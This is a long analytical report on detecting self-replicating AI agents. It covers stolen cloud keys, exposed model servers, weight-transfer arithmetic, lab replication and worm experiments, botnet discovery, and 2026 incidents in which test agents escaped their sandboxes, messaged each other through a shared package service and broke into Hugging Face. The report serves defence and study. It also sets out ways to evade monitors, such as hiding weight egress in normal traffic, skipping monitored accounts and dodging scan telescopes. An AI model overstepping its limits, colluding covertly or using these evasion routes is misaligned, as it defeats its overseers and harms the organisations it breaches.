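Thieves can avoid early warnings too. Help Net Security describes a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victim's alerts. Cloud providers may not question larger requests either. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* reports that providers treat stolen calls as ordinary use and charge the customer for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that, in the incidents Google investigated,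 charges at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves.

One intruder did almost everything a replicating AI would need to do in a stolen cloud account. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes how the intruder used a developer's exposed GitHub token to get into a company's Google Cloud account. The intruder switched on an AI service, installed other AI software, opened it to the internet and created a new identity with permission to return later. The intruder then asked for a higher quota, the limit on how many GPUs the account could use, and went on to run several large machines at the company's expense.

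Several of these steps would make good warning signs. A cloud company has to process a request for more GPUs, so it has a chance to contact the account's owner before the new machines start. In several incidents that Google's investigators handled, the AI service had been off until the thieves enabled it. When a company turns on an AI service for the first time, someone there usually knows about it, so an alert at that moment could help the company spot a theft before the first large charge.

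### Companies that sell access to AI models

A company that sells access to an AI model could read an agent's prompts and learn what the agent is trying to do, but a cloud provider renting out a GPU could not.

Bollinger and colleagues think this makes AI services the best place to look. A cybersecurity director they interviewed said that a frontier model (one of the most capable available) needs at least 8 to 16 GPUs, and that some designs need 72 or more. Few companies run such machines, so any agent that depends on a frontier model has to send its prompts to one of them. Outsiders could watch for connections to those companies' known internet addresses even without seeing the prompts. The director considered this the most reliable detection strategy available. Another interviewee said that models that run on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 are "really not that smart".

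This argument holds only if replication requires a frontier model. Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one GPU, completed the chain of break-ins across four countries in Air and colleagues' study, and small models are still improving. Small models may well be worse at earning money or avoiding investigators, but an agent could use one for routine work and send only the hardest problems to a commercial service.

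Many AI servers also run outside the large companies. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that researchers found 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. About half could carry out actions as well as write text. Ollama does not require a password by default. An agent could use one of these servers without renting a GPU, copying weights or opening an account with an AI company.

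Criminals already run agents using AI models on other people's open servers. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes three operators who used Zenity's decoy AI servers this way between March and May 2026. Infobae reports that one of them sent a 140,000-character prompt to direct an attack on a French auction site. The owner of a real server might find such a prompt in the logs, but someone who leaves a server open to the internet probably isn't checking them.

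The agent with the "Skynet" mode that Symantec captured in summer 2026 was built for the same purpose. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) explains that using a stranger's server or a stolen key makes the victim pay, hides the operators and protects them from bans by AI companies. The instructions that reached Symantec's decoy came with definitions of about 74 tools, and they described password theft as ordinary programming work to get around a commercial model's refusals.

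A day later, the decoy received a request from another address to decode a script that installed mining software. Mining is another workload a provider could recognise, and a processor at full load is much easier to notice than a few stolen prompts. But the script seemed to be meant for camera servers, and few of their owners would measure processor use.

Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests came from visitors looking for AI servers or exposed files, or trying stolen keys, so the total does not measure how far the "Skynet" agent had spread. TechRadar notes that Symantec did not report how many attackers were involved or how many real systems they had taken over.

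AI companies do find many people who misuse their services. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated checks and human investigation. The number of attack techniques an account used was a poor guide to how dangerous it was. The highest-risk group, which ran an espionage campaign against governments and infrastructure, used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The group stood out because it used an agent that carried out one stage of an attack after another without waiting for a person.

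This suggests that an AI company looking for replication should examine whole sequences of requests. Breaking into a server might be a lawful security test, and installing a model is routine. An agent that does both, then starts the new model and gives it the agent's own instructions, is much more suspicious. Anthropic has started developing ways to detect such long chains of autonomous action. The 832 accounts cannot show how well these methods will work, because they all belonged to people Anthropic had caught, mostly criminals using AI as a tool.

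Even a company that runs the model may not have the prompts. Bollinger and colleagues note that some business customers can turn off all logging of inputs and outputs. If an agent uses a key stolen from such a customer, the AI company may know little more than the number of requests and the customer's name.

Stolen access is also for sale. One reseller that Google investigated charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of leading models. An AI that bought access this way would share stolen keys with the reseller's other customers, so the AI company would find it hard to tell their requests apart. But the supply is unreliable. The reseller announced several outages, probably because victims had discovered the thefts and revoked their keys.

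### Privacy and customers' trust

Cloud customers store medical records, unpublished research and trade secrets on rented machines, and they would object if the provider searched those machines for AI agents. Rahman and Tajdari present their counters as a way to avoid this conflict, since power and temperature readings do not reveal a customer's prompts or data. They add that a provider could set the alert threshold high enough not to bother lawful customers, though it would then miss more AI agents.

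More detailed measurements can reveal sensitive information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which people used physical signals from chips to work out the structure and weights of neural networks. In other work they cite, researchers reconstructed a user's text from the pattern of activity across a model's parts. A provider that fitted a fast probe to every GPU would therefore be collecting data that a thief or a government might want. Readings taken once a second and deleted after a few days would carry less risk.

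Checking for unexpected GPUs is even less intrusive, because the provider already knows which machines each customer has started in order to charge for them. It would only need to look at that information sooner.

### Hourly instead of monthly checks

Suppose a replicating AI runs each copy on a GPU in a different stolen cloud account, and the number of copies would double every three days if nobody intervened. None of the account owners normally uses a GPU, so when they learn about the machine, they recognise it as a mistake or a theft. Each owner then takes a day to shut it down.

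If the owners rely on monthly bills, they learn about a machine 15 days after it starts, on average. Each copy therefore runs for about 16 days. At 0.23 new copies a day, it makes 3.7 others, so the number of copies grows. If the cloud company instead checks for unexpected GPUs every hour and warns the owner, each copy runs for about one day and makes 0.24 others, so the number shrinks. The table also includes the 53-minute doubling time from Palisade's simulator.

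| How the owner learns of the GPU | New copies per copy, doubling every 3 days | New copies per copy, doubling every 53 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill, shutdown a day later | 3.7 | About 300 |
| Hourly check, shutdown a day later | 0.24 | 19 |
| Hourly check, immediate automatic shutdown | 0.005 | 0.4 |

This works even if the owner thinks the GPU is mining cryptocurrency and never suspects an AI, although nobody would then warn the owners of the other accounts.

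Hourly checks would also produce more false alerts. If one check in 100,000 wrongly flagged an account, a provider with a million accounts would have 10 false alerts a month from monthly checks and 7,200 from hourly ones, since a month has about 720 hours. The increase would be smaller if the provider did not repeat alerts about the same machine. Automatic shutdown would interrupt a lawful customer each time an alert was false, so most providers would probably prefer to send a warning first, which would be fast enough for the slower AI but not for the faster one.

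The provider would also need to count running machines rather than track charges, which can take hours or even a day to appear in a customer's account. Even then, the check would miss a copy hidden among hundreds of GPUs that a company regularly rents.

The largest weakness of hourly checks is that an AI can run copies in places that don't have them. Suppose only some of the stolen accounts are checked hourly, and the owners of the rest wait for their monthly bills. At the three-day doubling time, about 78% of copies would have to be in the accounts with hourly checks before each copy produced, on average, fewer than one new copy. If the AI put a quarter of its copies in the other accounts, or on an open server whose owner never looked at it, the total would keep growing.

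## Network traffic from weight copies and hijacked machines

No cloud company is checking for unexpected GPUs when a copy runs on a hijacked machine, but the copy's weights still have to reach the machine over a network. The common objection to undetected replication, that somebody would notice such a large transfer at once, is strong for the largest models but weak for small ones, which are the most likely to fit on hijacked hardware. The evidence comes from simple arithmetic, two laboratory studies published in 2026, and botnets that spread through household devices.

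### How long a copy takes to send

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) times the number of bits that store each one. Developers often publish models at 16 bits per parameter. Anyone can round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits, which shrinks the file to half or a quarter of its size but makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 gigabytes.

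| Model | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 20 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 4 bits | 0.77 GB | 6 seconds | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| 9 billion parameters, 4 bits | 4.5 GB | 36 seconds | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2.6 hours | 13 hours |
| A very large model | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 4.6 days |

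The times are for a connection that nothing else is using. The fastest speed is typical of a server and the slower two of home connections, which often upload more slowly than they download.

A transfer of a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) would stand out almost anywhere outside a data centre, since most households take many months to upload that much. A 4.5-gigabyte download is only about the size of a high-definition film. If one household in ten downloads that much on a typical evening, seeing such a download raises the odds that a copy has arrived at most tenfold. Because hardly any household has a copy, the odds would still be very low.

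The models that are easiest to hide are also the least capable. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put the smallest model in the table, Google's Gemma 3, on a cheap home computer and let it control three household devices. It followed its rules at first, but then issued a command for a garage light that did not exist. A model like that could hardly break into a server. But small models keep improving, so the file a capable agent needs keeps shrinking, which weakens the objection.

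### Who has a record of the transfer

If the model is secret, its weights first have to leave the developer's network. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard, aimed mainly at skilled non-state attackers. Its more than 100 controls included a preliminary limit on egress, the data flowing out of the computing environments that hold the weights. A year earlier RAND, an American research organisation, had set out five levels of security for model weights, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states.

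An egress limit can help with detection even if it doesn't block a transfer, because it makes the transfer last longer. A terabyte of weights would take 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection, but more than nine days if the limit left only 10 megabits per second to spare. An analyst who took two days to open the alert would be too late to stop the faster transfer, but could still stop the slower one before most of the weights had been copied.

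An AI could try to stay below the limit by hiding its weights in the developer's normal traffic. If an AI service sends its customers 100 billion tokens a day, or about 400 gigabytes of text, sending a terabyte of weights over 30 days would increase that traffic by 8%. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 would reduce the increase to 2%. An alarm for sudden peaks would probably miss both. The developer would do better to compare the data leaving its network with the number of tokens its models have produced, since the two should rise and fall together.

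None of this helps against a copy that stays in the developer's own data centre. It also doesn't help with models that anyone can download, because an AI running on one doesn't need to steal the weights, and its download looks like any other.

Model libraries such as Hugging Face record each download, but an AI's downloads of a popular model would be hard to pick out, because people and programs download the most popular models millions of times a month. If an AI downloaded its weights 1,000 times in a month when lawful users downloaded the same file 5 million times, it would account for only about one download in 5,000. Repeated downloads are not suspicious either, because many companies' servers download a model again each time they start. The AI could also avoid the library after the first download by sending the file directly from one hijacked machine to the next.

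The best evidence is the weight file on the receiving machine. Software can compare the file's digital fingerprint with those of published models, which identifies the model even if the AI has renamed the file. Changing a single parameter would change the fingerprint, but a 4.5-gigabyte file that nobody remembers installing would still be worth investigating. A company might find the file in a routine inventory of its servers, but the owner of a television box would have no practical way to look for it.

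Internet carriers can see which addresses exchanged data, when, and how much. To save effort, many record only a sample of the traffic, perhaps one packet in 1,000. A 4.5-gigabyte file of model weights travels in about 3 million packets, so the sample would include about 3,000. The carrier would therefore have a record of the transfer, but no reason to single it out from the films that people stream and download. If the file moved between two machines in the same building, the carrier would have no record of it.

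### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, examined how small the hardware could be. It considered an AI that spreads through household devices and runs its weights on them. The AI would have to find a device, gain the ability to run programs on it, transfer the weights and supporting software, start inference, and repeat the process from the new device. Zhou and Freeman tested parts of this sequence separately.

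In the best-known test, Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with 26 billion parameters, ran across 15 unbranded Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, so each held a part of it. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 100-word paragraph would take nearly six minutes.

In another test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, set up inference on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the hardware ranged from Nvidia's small Jetson Nano boards and Apple computers to specialised data-centre chips. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the model's success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed its notes to the next. An AI that spread this way could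 therefore get better at installing itself without any change to its weights.

The test closest to replication used eight simulated Android devices on Google's cloud. GLM-5.2, a publicly available model with 744 billion parameters, had to move from device to device, transfer files and start an inference server on each. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

Breaking in was trivial because the researchers had left a port for software developers open on every device, with no password. Saxton notes that the researchers therefore call the result an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". GLM-5.2's weights take up more than a terabyte, so instead of copying itself, it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. Tom's Hardware points out that no other open model the researchers tested could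 complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The experiment showed that a large model can spread a small one through unlocked devices, but not that a small model can spread by itself.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Their projection uses an index of general AI ability. It is a reasonable guide to when a small model might pass the same simplified test, but it gives little indication of how that model would cope with locked ports.

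Even a capable small model would be slow on such hardware. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that, at the speed of the TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to set up inference on a new device, and Gemma would take 71 to 150 hours. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. At 100 megabits per second, sending Qwen's weights would take six minutes, so there would be little time to catch the transfer, while the processor would be busy for a day or longer.

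Tom's Hardware argues that multi-gigabyte transfers and constant communication between the machines would make the activity very easy to detect. The size of the transfers would be less noticeable than this suggests, because Gemma's weights take up about 13 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and split across 15 machines, each would receive less than one gigabyte.

The boxes need not exchange much data either. If each box holds a few layers of the model and passes its result to the next, each link carries roughly 10 kilobytes per token. At 0.39 tokens a second, that is 4 kilobytes a second, less than a phone call. Other ways of dividing a model require much more. The pattern of traffic would be a better clue than the volume, since TV boxes in unrelated homes have little reason to stay in contact with one another all day.

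Zhou and Freeman also estimated that an AI controlling 2 million such devices, about as many as the Kimwolf botnet, could run roughly 133,000 copies of Gemma. Together the devices would have the computing power of only about 40 H100 GPUs, so an AI that wanted to think quickly would do far better to rent or hijack a few good servers. The advantage of the devices is that their owners are unlikely to notice anything.

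Tom's Hardware calculates that one agent would take about 6,300 years to infect 2 million devices, but copies would work in parallel. An AI that started on one device and doubled its reach every three days would infect 2 million in about nine weeks if it never ran short of targets. The slow start would still give defenders time to respond if they were monitoring for it.

Internet providers may be the most promising place to look, because they know which customer is using each address. Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026) lists the study's proposed defences, which include monitoring for large transfers of model files and for devices scanning the network. Internet providers could then restrict or quarantine infected devices. By the condition derived earlier, they would have to do this within 4.3 days of each infection on average to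 stop an AI that doubled every three days, so a letter to the customer would be too slow.

### The Toronto worm

In June 2026 a team led from the University of Toronto published an experiment in which the main task was breaking into machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues) describes a worm that uses an AI model to work out a separate attack on each machine. It started on one machine with no knowledge of the network around it, whereas Air and colleagues had told their agents which machine to attack.

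The agent used a publicly available 2025 model that fits on a single data-centre GPU. Models of that size tend to lose track of long tasks, so the researchers divided the work into eight phases, from finding machines on the network to launching a new copy. In each phase, the harness calls the model separately to draft a plan, remove steps that have already failed, choose an action, summarise the result and judge whether the attack is making progress. After several failures in a row, the agent tries another possible weakness.

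The worm sends its weights only to captured machines with a suitable GPU. On any other machine it installs only the harness, which sends its prompts to a captured GPU server. The copies share stolen passwords and reserve their targets so that two of them do not attack the same machine. If one GPU server disappears, the others take over its work.

The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which included Linux and Windows servers and simulated household devices. Each run lasted seven days without human involvement.

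| Average per run | Result |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Machines under the worm's full control | 23.1 |
| Machines running a new copy | 20.4 of 33 |
| Generations of copies | 5.1 (at most 7) |

Only 44% of the worm's attempts gained full control of a machine, mostly because the model made mistakes in the attack code. But the worm could keep trying, and a later copy often succeeded where an earlier one had failed. It also used published descriptions to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended. On machines with those weaknesses, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

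The worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The number of copies grew by about three a day at first, then more slowly as the remaining machines proved harder to attack. It did not double at regular intervals, so the doubling formula may not apply to every case, although a network of 33 machines may be too small to show exponential growth.

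The results probably overstate how fast such a worm would spread in a real company. Every machine had at least one exploitable weakness and could be reached from every other machine, and no firewall or antivirus software was running. In the main runs, a shared pool of GPUs supplied all the computing power, so the worm could run without first getting a server of its own. In a separate test with real GPUs, it installed the model and a working copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly calls the experiment stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation.

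The worm left several clear traces because the researchers had deliberately not taught it to hide. Its copies contacted one another through unusual network ports, added new login keys to the machines they captured, and tried the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. Guan and colleagues warn that a future worm could avoid these behaviors or use its administrator rights to delete the logs.

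The worm's connections to its AI model would be harder to remove as a trace. For each target, a captured machine without a GPU would connect hundreds of times to the server that runs the model. A company's web server might have a legitimate reason to contact an AI model that often, but a printer or security camera probably would not, so even a simple rule about which devices may contact GPU servers could reveal the worm.

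The worm is also hard to remove because surviving copies can attack a repaired machine again and may already hold its passwords. The company would have to isolate the infected machines from one another, change the passwords and fix the weaknesses before reconnecting them.

### How researchers discover botnets

Botnets are the closest real example of software spreading through other people's devices. Researchers discover them in several ways, some of which a replicating AI might avoid more easily than others.

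Many botnets find new victims by contacting internet addresses at random. Some researchers monitor large blocks of addresses that no machine uses, where any traffic is likely to come from a scan or a mistake. If they monitor 0.3% of all addresses, a machine that tries 1,000 at random has a 95% chance of contacting at least one of theirs. An AI that instead chose 20 targets from a public search engine for internet-connected devices might contact none. Even if it did contact one, that alone would not identify the AI, because thousands of other programs are scanning the internet at the same time.

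Decoys can also capture the malicious program itself. Researchers can then analyze it to find the addresses it receives commands from. If they take over one of those addresses, infected machines contact their server, and the researchers can count them.

Complaints are another source of evidence. They mostly come from the targets of denial-of-service attacks, in which a botnet floods a website with so much traffic that it stops responding. Owners of infected devices rarely complain, because their devices usually keep working.

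The Mirai botnet's scans were recorded from the day it began spreading, 1 August 2016, but the first public analysis of the program did not appear until 31 August. Mirai scanned the internet for household devices and tried common default passwords. "Understanding the Mirai Botnet" later reconstructed its growth from scans of unused addresses. The number of infected devices doubled about every 75 minutes at first and reached nearly 65,000 in 20 hours. Most people outside the security industry heard of Mirai only after large attacks in September and October.

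Kimwolf, which mainly hijacks Android TV boxes, took longer to become publicly known. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that Kimwolf's operators had been running a botnet called Aisuru since August 2024 and moved to TV boxes around August 2025. According to Hive Security, the Chinese research laboratory XLab and Synthient, a start-up that tracks proxy services, first identified Kimwolf in October 2025. This suggests that detection took about two months, although neither date is exact.

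Wider recognition took about two more months. In *Kimwolf Exposed*, XLab describes how on 30 November it captured a new version of the program and took over one of its control addresses. CyberInsider reports that 1.83 million internet addresses contacted XLab's server on 4 December alone. The number of devices is uncertain, because home connections change address and some devices may have used other control servers. Thailand's national cyber-security team, ThaiCERT, published a warning on 19 December, *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025).

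Some people knew a good deal about the botnet before that. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, describes a chat group in which sellers offered access to infected devices. Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, had told Krebs about the group in late October. On 24 November a member posted an internet address that was relaying traffic through Kimwolf's boxes, two weeks before XLab cited the same address. The most useful early evidence came from people talking about the botnet, which an AI working alone would not need to do.

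Kimwolf issued 1.7 billion attack commands over three days in late November, according to ThaiCERT. SecurityWeek reports that its attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, but that observers mistakenly blamed them on Aisuru. The targets knew immediately that they were under attack, but it took much longer to work out which devices were responsible and how they had been infected.

The way Kimwolf spread also helped conceal it. Many cheap TV boxes come with software that lets strangers route internet traffic through the owner's home, a service called a residential proxy. Kimwolf's operators used these services to get to devices behind home routers, so their scans did not have to reach the unused public addresses that researchers monitor. KrebsOnSecurity reported in January 2026 that attackers had been exploiting the underlying weakness for months.

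Kimwolf had many potential targets. Security Boulevard's *What's On the Tube Or Rather in the Tube* reports that Synthient found 67% of the Android devices had no authentication and about 6 million internet addresses were vulnerable. Kimwolf could find and infect a new box within minutes of its owner connecting it. Break-ins were trivial in Anthropic's experiment because it assumed the same kind of open ports, so that assumption was less artificial than it sounds.

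An AI that doubled every three days would double about 20 times in two months, reaching a million copies if it had enough devices. It might also stay hidden longer than Kimwolf, because it could run its own weights without attacking websites or selling access. If every copy made its own decisions, researchers would have no central control address to take over. But if a copy's model were split across several devices, those devices would have to keep communicating, and any that researchers captured might reveal the addresses of their neighbours.

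Kimwolf also continued after it was discovered. People tried to shut down its control servers in December 2025. Its developers changed it in response, and Unit 42 found the changed version on 3 February 2026.

### How long intruders stay in company networks

Company networks usually have better records than home networks. Mandiant measures dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before someone detects it. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the global median at 14 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days a year earlier. Air and colleagues used a figure older than both of these for comparison.

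If an AI's copies doubled every three days, the increase from 11 to 14 days would allow one more doubling, from about 13 copies to 25. Fourteen days is also twice as long as the Toronto worm's runs, in which the worm reached most of the network.

Dwell times vary widely around the median. Criminals who want a ransom reveal themselves when they demand it, which lowers the median. Spies have no reason to reveal themselves, and Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) gives a dwell time of up to four months in espionage cases. An AI that only wanted computing power would have as little reason to reveal itself, though it would use far more of the processor than a spy would. The figures exclude intrusions that were never discovered.

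Mandiant (2026) attributes much of the increase to intruders who hid in edge devices, such as the routers and gateways that connect a company to the internet. These often lack the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Few edge devices could run a capable model, but one could run a harness that sends prompts to a GPU elsewhere, as the smaller machines did in the Toronto experiment. A company that cleaned its servers but overlooked the router could find new copies on those servers a week later.

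## How long detection took in recorded incidents

During 2026, several AI developers discovered that their own agents had acted outside the limits of a test or training run. These incidents show how long it took a developer, a victim or an automated check to notice something, and how much longer it took anyone to understand it. They don't show how fast an AI would spread, because none of these agents became a self-sustaining replicator. The developers also had the advantage of transcripts of what each agent had done, which a cloud company or the owner of a hijacked server would lack.

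### OpenAI's warnings before the July attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and both companies have since published timelines. OpenAI's technical report traces the events back to April. The agents worked in closed environments and got software packages from a shared service called Artifactory. On 20 April an agent left a file of its own on this service, the first such file that investigators have confirmed. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a file missing from its task. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that were supposed to work separately were using the service to leave each other messages.

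By 26 May, agents had also reached the public internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed unauthorised internet access. Strictly speaking, the agents had now been detected, five weeks after the first file and two weeks after the first note, because someone had recognised what they were doing. But six weeks later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand its significance.

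The next warning came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for network services that respond. Agents had obtained administrator rights over the package service the evening before, so the warning came within about a day. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software weaknesses into working attacks, and also found the message board. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop.

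The mistake was probably easy to make. A test of hacking skills produces traffic that looks like hacking, so a port sweep during one is weak evidence of trouble. The responders had also correctly identified the source of the traffic, which may have made it seem harmless.

The agents stayed active for another week, until they overloaded the package service and it became unavailable late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had taken control. They took the service offline and had a rebuilt version running early the next morning, with some of the weaknesses fixed. They found these signs because the agents had broken a service that staff needed, so a smaller or quieter group might have kept its access for longer.

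OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. They had a new message board by that afternoon. OpenAI's next reported alert came eleven and a half days later.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used existing users' accounts to create a repository and a small web application on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI found no evidence connecting these to the July attack. Hugging Face's customers create repositories and applications all the time, so its staff would have had little reason to look at these.

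The intrusion began on Saturday 11 July. Agents first obtained internal data from one of Hugging Face's production machines at 04:38 UTC, and ran their first command on one at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents last acted at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off their network access. Detection and response together therefore took less than 58 hours from the first theft of internal data. Mandiant's median for detection alone, measured mostly on human intruders, is almost six times as long.

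Hugging Face could have been faster still. On 27 July it published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's summary of that account, *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, AI-based tools had connected several weak signals and identified a wider attack, but they did not mark the alert as critical, and nobody paged the on-call team immediately. Hugging Face said this cost it valuable response time.

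ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) gives the same explanation. noze instead reports that the signals were never connected during the attack. That is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's first disclosure, which says that correlating signals revealed the intrusion. The failure more likely occurred after the tools had connected the signals.

None of the three summaries gives the time of the alert, so it is unclear how much of the weekend passed before a person read it. However, Hugging Face changed its system so that a severe alert now pages someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

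The number of events made the attack hard to follow, according to the company's description, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which led nowhere, and defenders had to connect thousands of weak signals while the agents kept trying new routes. But this activity also gave the detection software thousands of chances to detect the attack. An intruder that took only a few dozen actions over the same weekend would have left far fewer signals to connect.

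Hugging Face also recognised quickly that it was dealing with AI. Five days after the break-in began, the company publicly attributed it to an autonomous agent system, although it did not yet know which model was responsible. It first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

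### How many agents took part

Hugging Face saw the attack from outside, while Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it from inside OpenAI on behalf of METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Together the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

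OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for its tests, and some of them found the board. They had not copied themselves. More than 50 had joined within a few hours of the first message. Wijk and colleagues report that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part. The group grew by recruiting agents that were already running, so it needed no new servers or transfers of weights, and a search for either would have missed it.

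The attack was also weakening before Hugging Face stopped it. Many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. They could not establish why so many ended at once. noze reports that recovered actions fell from 7,677 on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday. A self-sustaining AI would not depend on a test that someone else had started, so a weekend's delay in detecting it could do more harm.

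### Why OpenAI took a week longer

OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and ran the servers they started from, but it recognised the attack a week after Hugging Face did. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

*OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, a Reuters story published by Republic World, dates the companies' first communication about the hack to around 20 July. Its sources may not have known about the earlier enquiry, or may not have counted it. They said OpenAI noticed its agents' role only after Hugging Face had contained the attack and someone had alerted the FBI.

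The alert that led OpenAI to the answer was about a different problem. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its monitoring tool reported unusual use of access rights connected with the package service. Agents in a later test run were interfering with OpenAI's infrastructure. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. By then the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

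On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. With both sets of evidence, the companies could connect the two incidents within about a day of OpenAI's alert. If the later agents had not set off that alert, OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to follow up the server name.

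OpenAI took longer to find everything it needed to shut down. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the research models had stopped. On 29 July they found another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which was still in use but produced little traffic. OpenAI did not find this model until nine days after it had made the link, even though it controlled its research systems and was searching them.

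| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First file left by an agent, 20 April | Internal team notices the board and internet access, around 26 May | About 36 days |
| Internal team notices | Monitoring tool reports a port sweep, 27 June | About 32 days |
| Port-sweep alert | Responders open an incident after the outage, 5 July | 8 days |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | Next reported alert, 19 July | 11.5 days |
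| Alert on 19 July | Responders begin stopping the tests | 5.5 hours |
| Alert on 19 July | Link to Hugging Face, 20 July | About 1 day |
| Link to Hugging Face | Leftover checkpoint found, 29 July | 9 days |

Fifty-five days passed between the internal team's first observation and the link with Hugging Face. An AI whose copies doubled every three days could have made about 330,000 copies in that time, given enough machines. The monitoring tool took about one of those days to react to the events of late June. Most of the rest passed after a person or a tool had already detected something, or while nobody was reviewing activity that OpenAI's systems had recorded.

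OpenAI has since expanded the monitoring of its agents' written reasoning and actions. It calculates that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, roughly two days after the agents regained internet access instead of eleven and a half. The comparison favours the new system because OpenAI already knew what kind of behaviour it had missed. The new rule for severe alerts is a more convincing improvement. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff would have needed a good reason to continue the June run, which they allowed to go on because they saw no need to stop it.

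### Incidents that Anthropic found months later

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a test environment that should have been sealed had internet access, and a Claude model trying to complete a hacking exercise broke into a real organisation's systems.

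The April incident went unrecognised for 12 to 16 weeks, but Anthropic found it about a day after starting to look. The company acknowledges that monitoring the test logs live, or reviewing them more thoroughly, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

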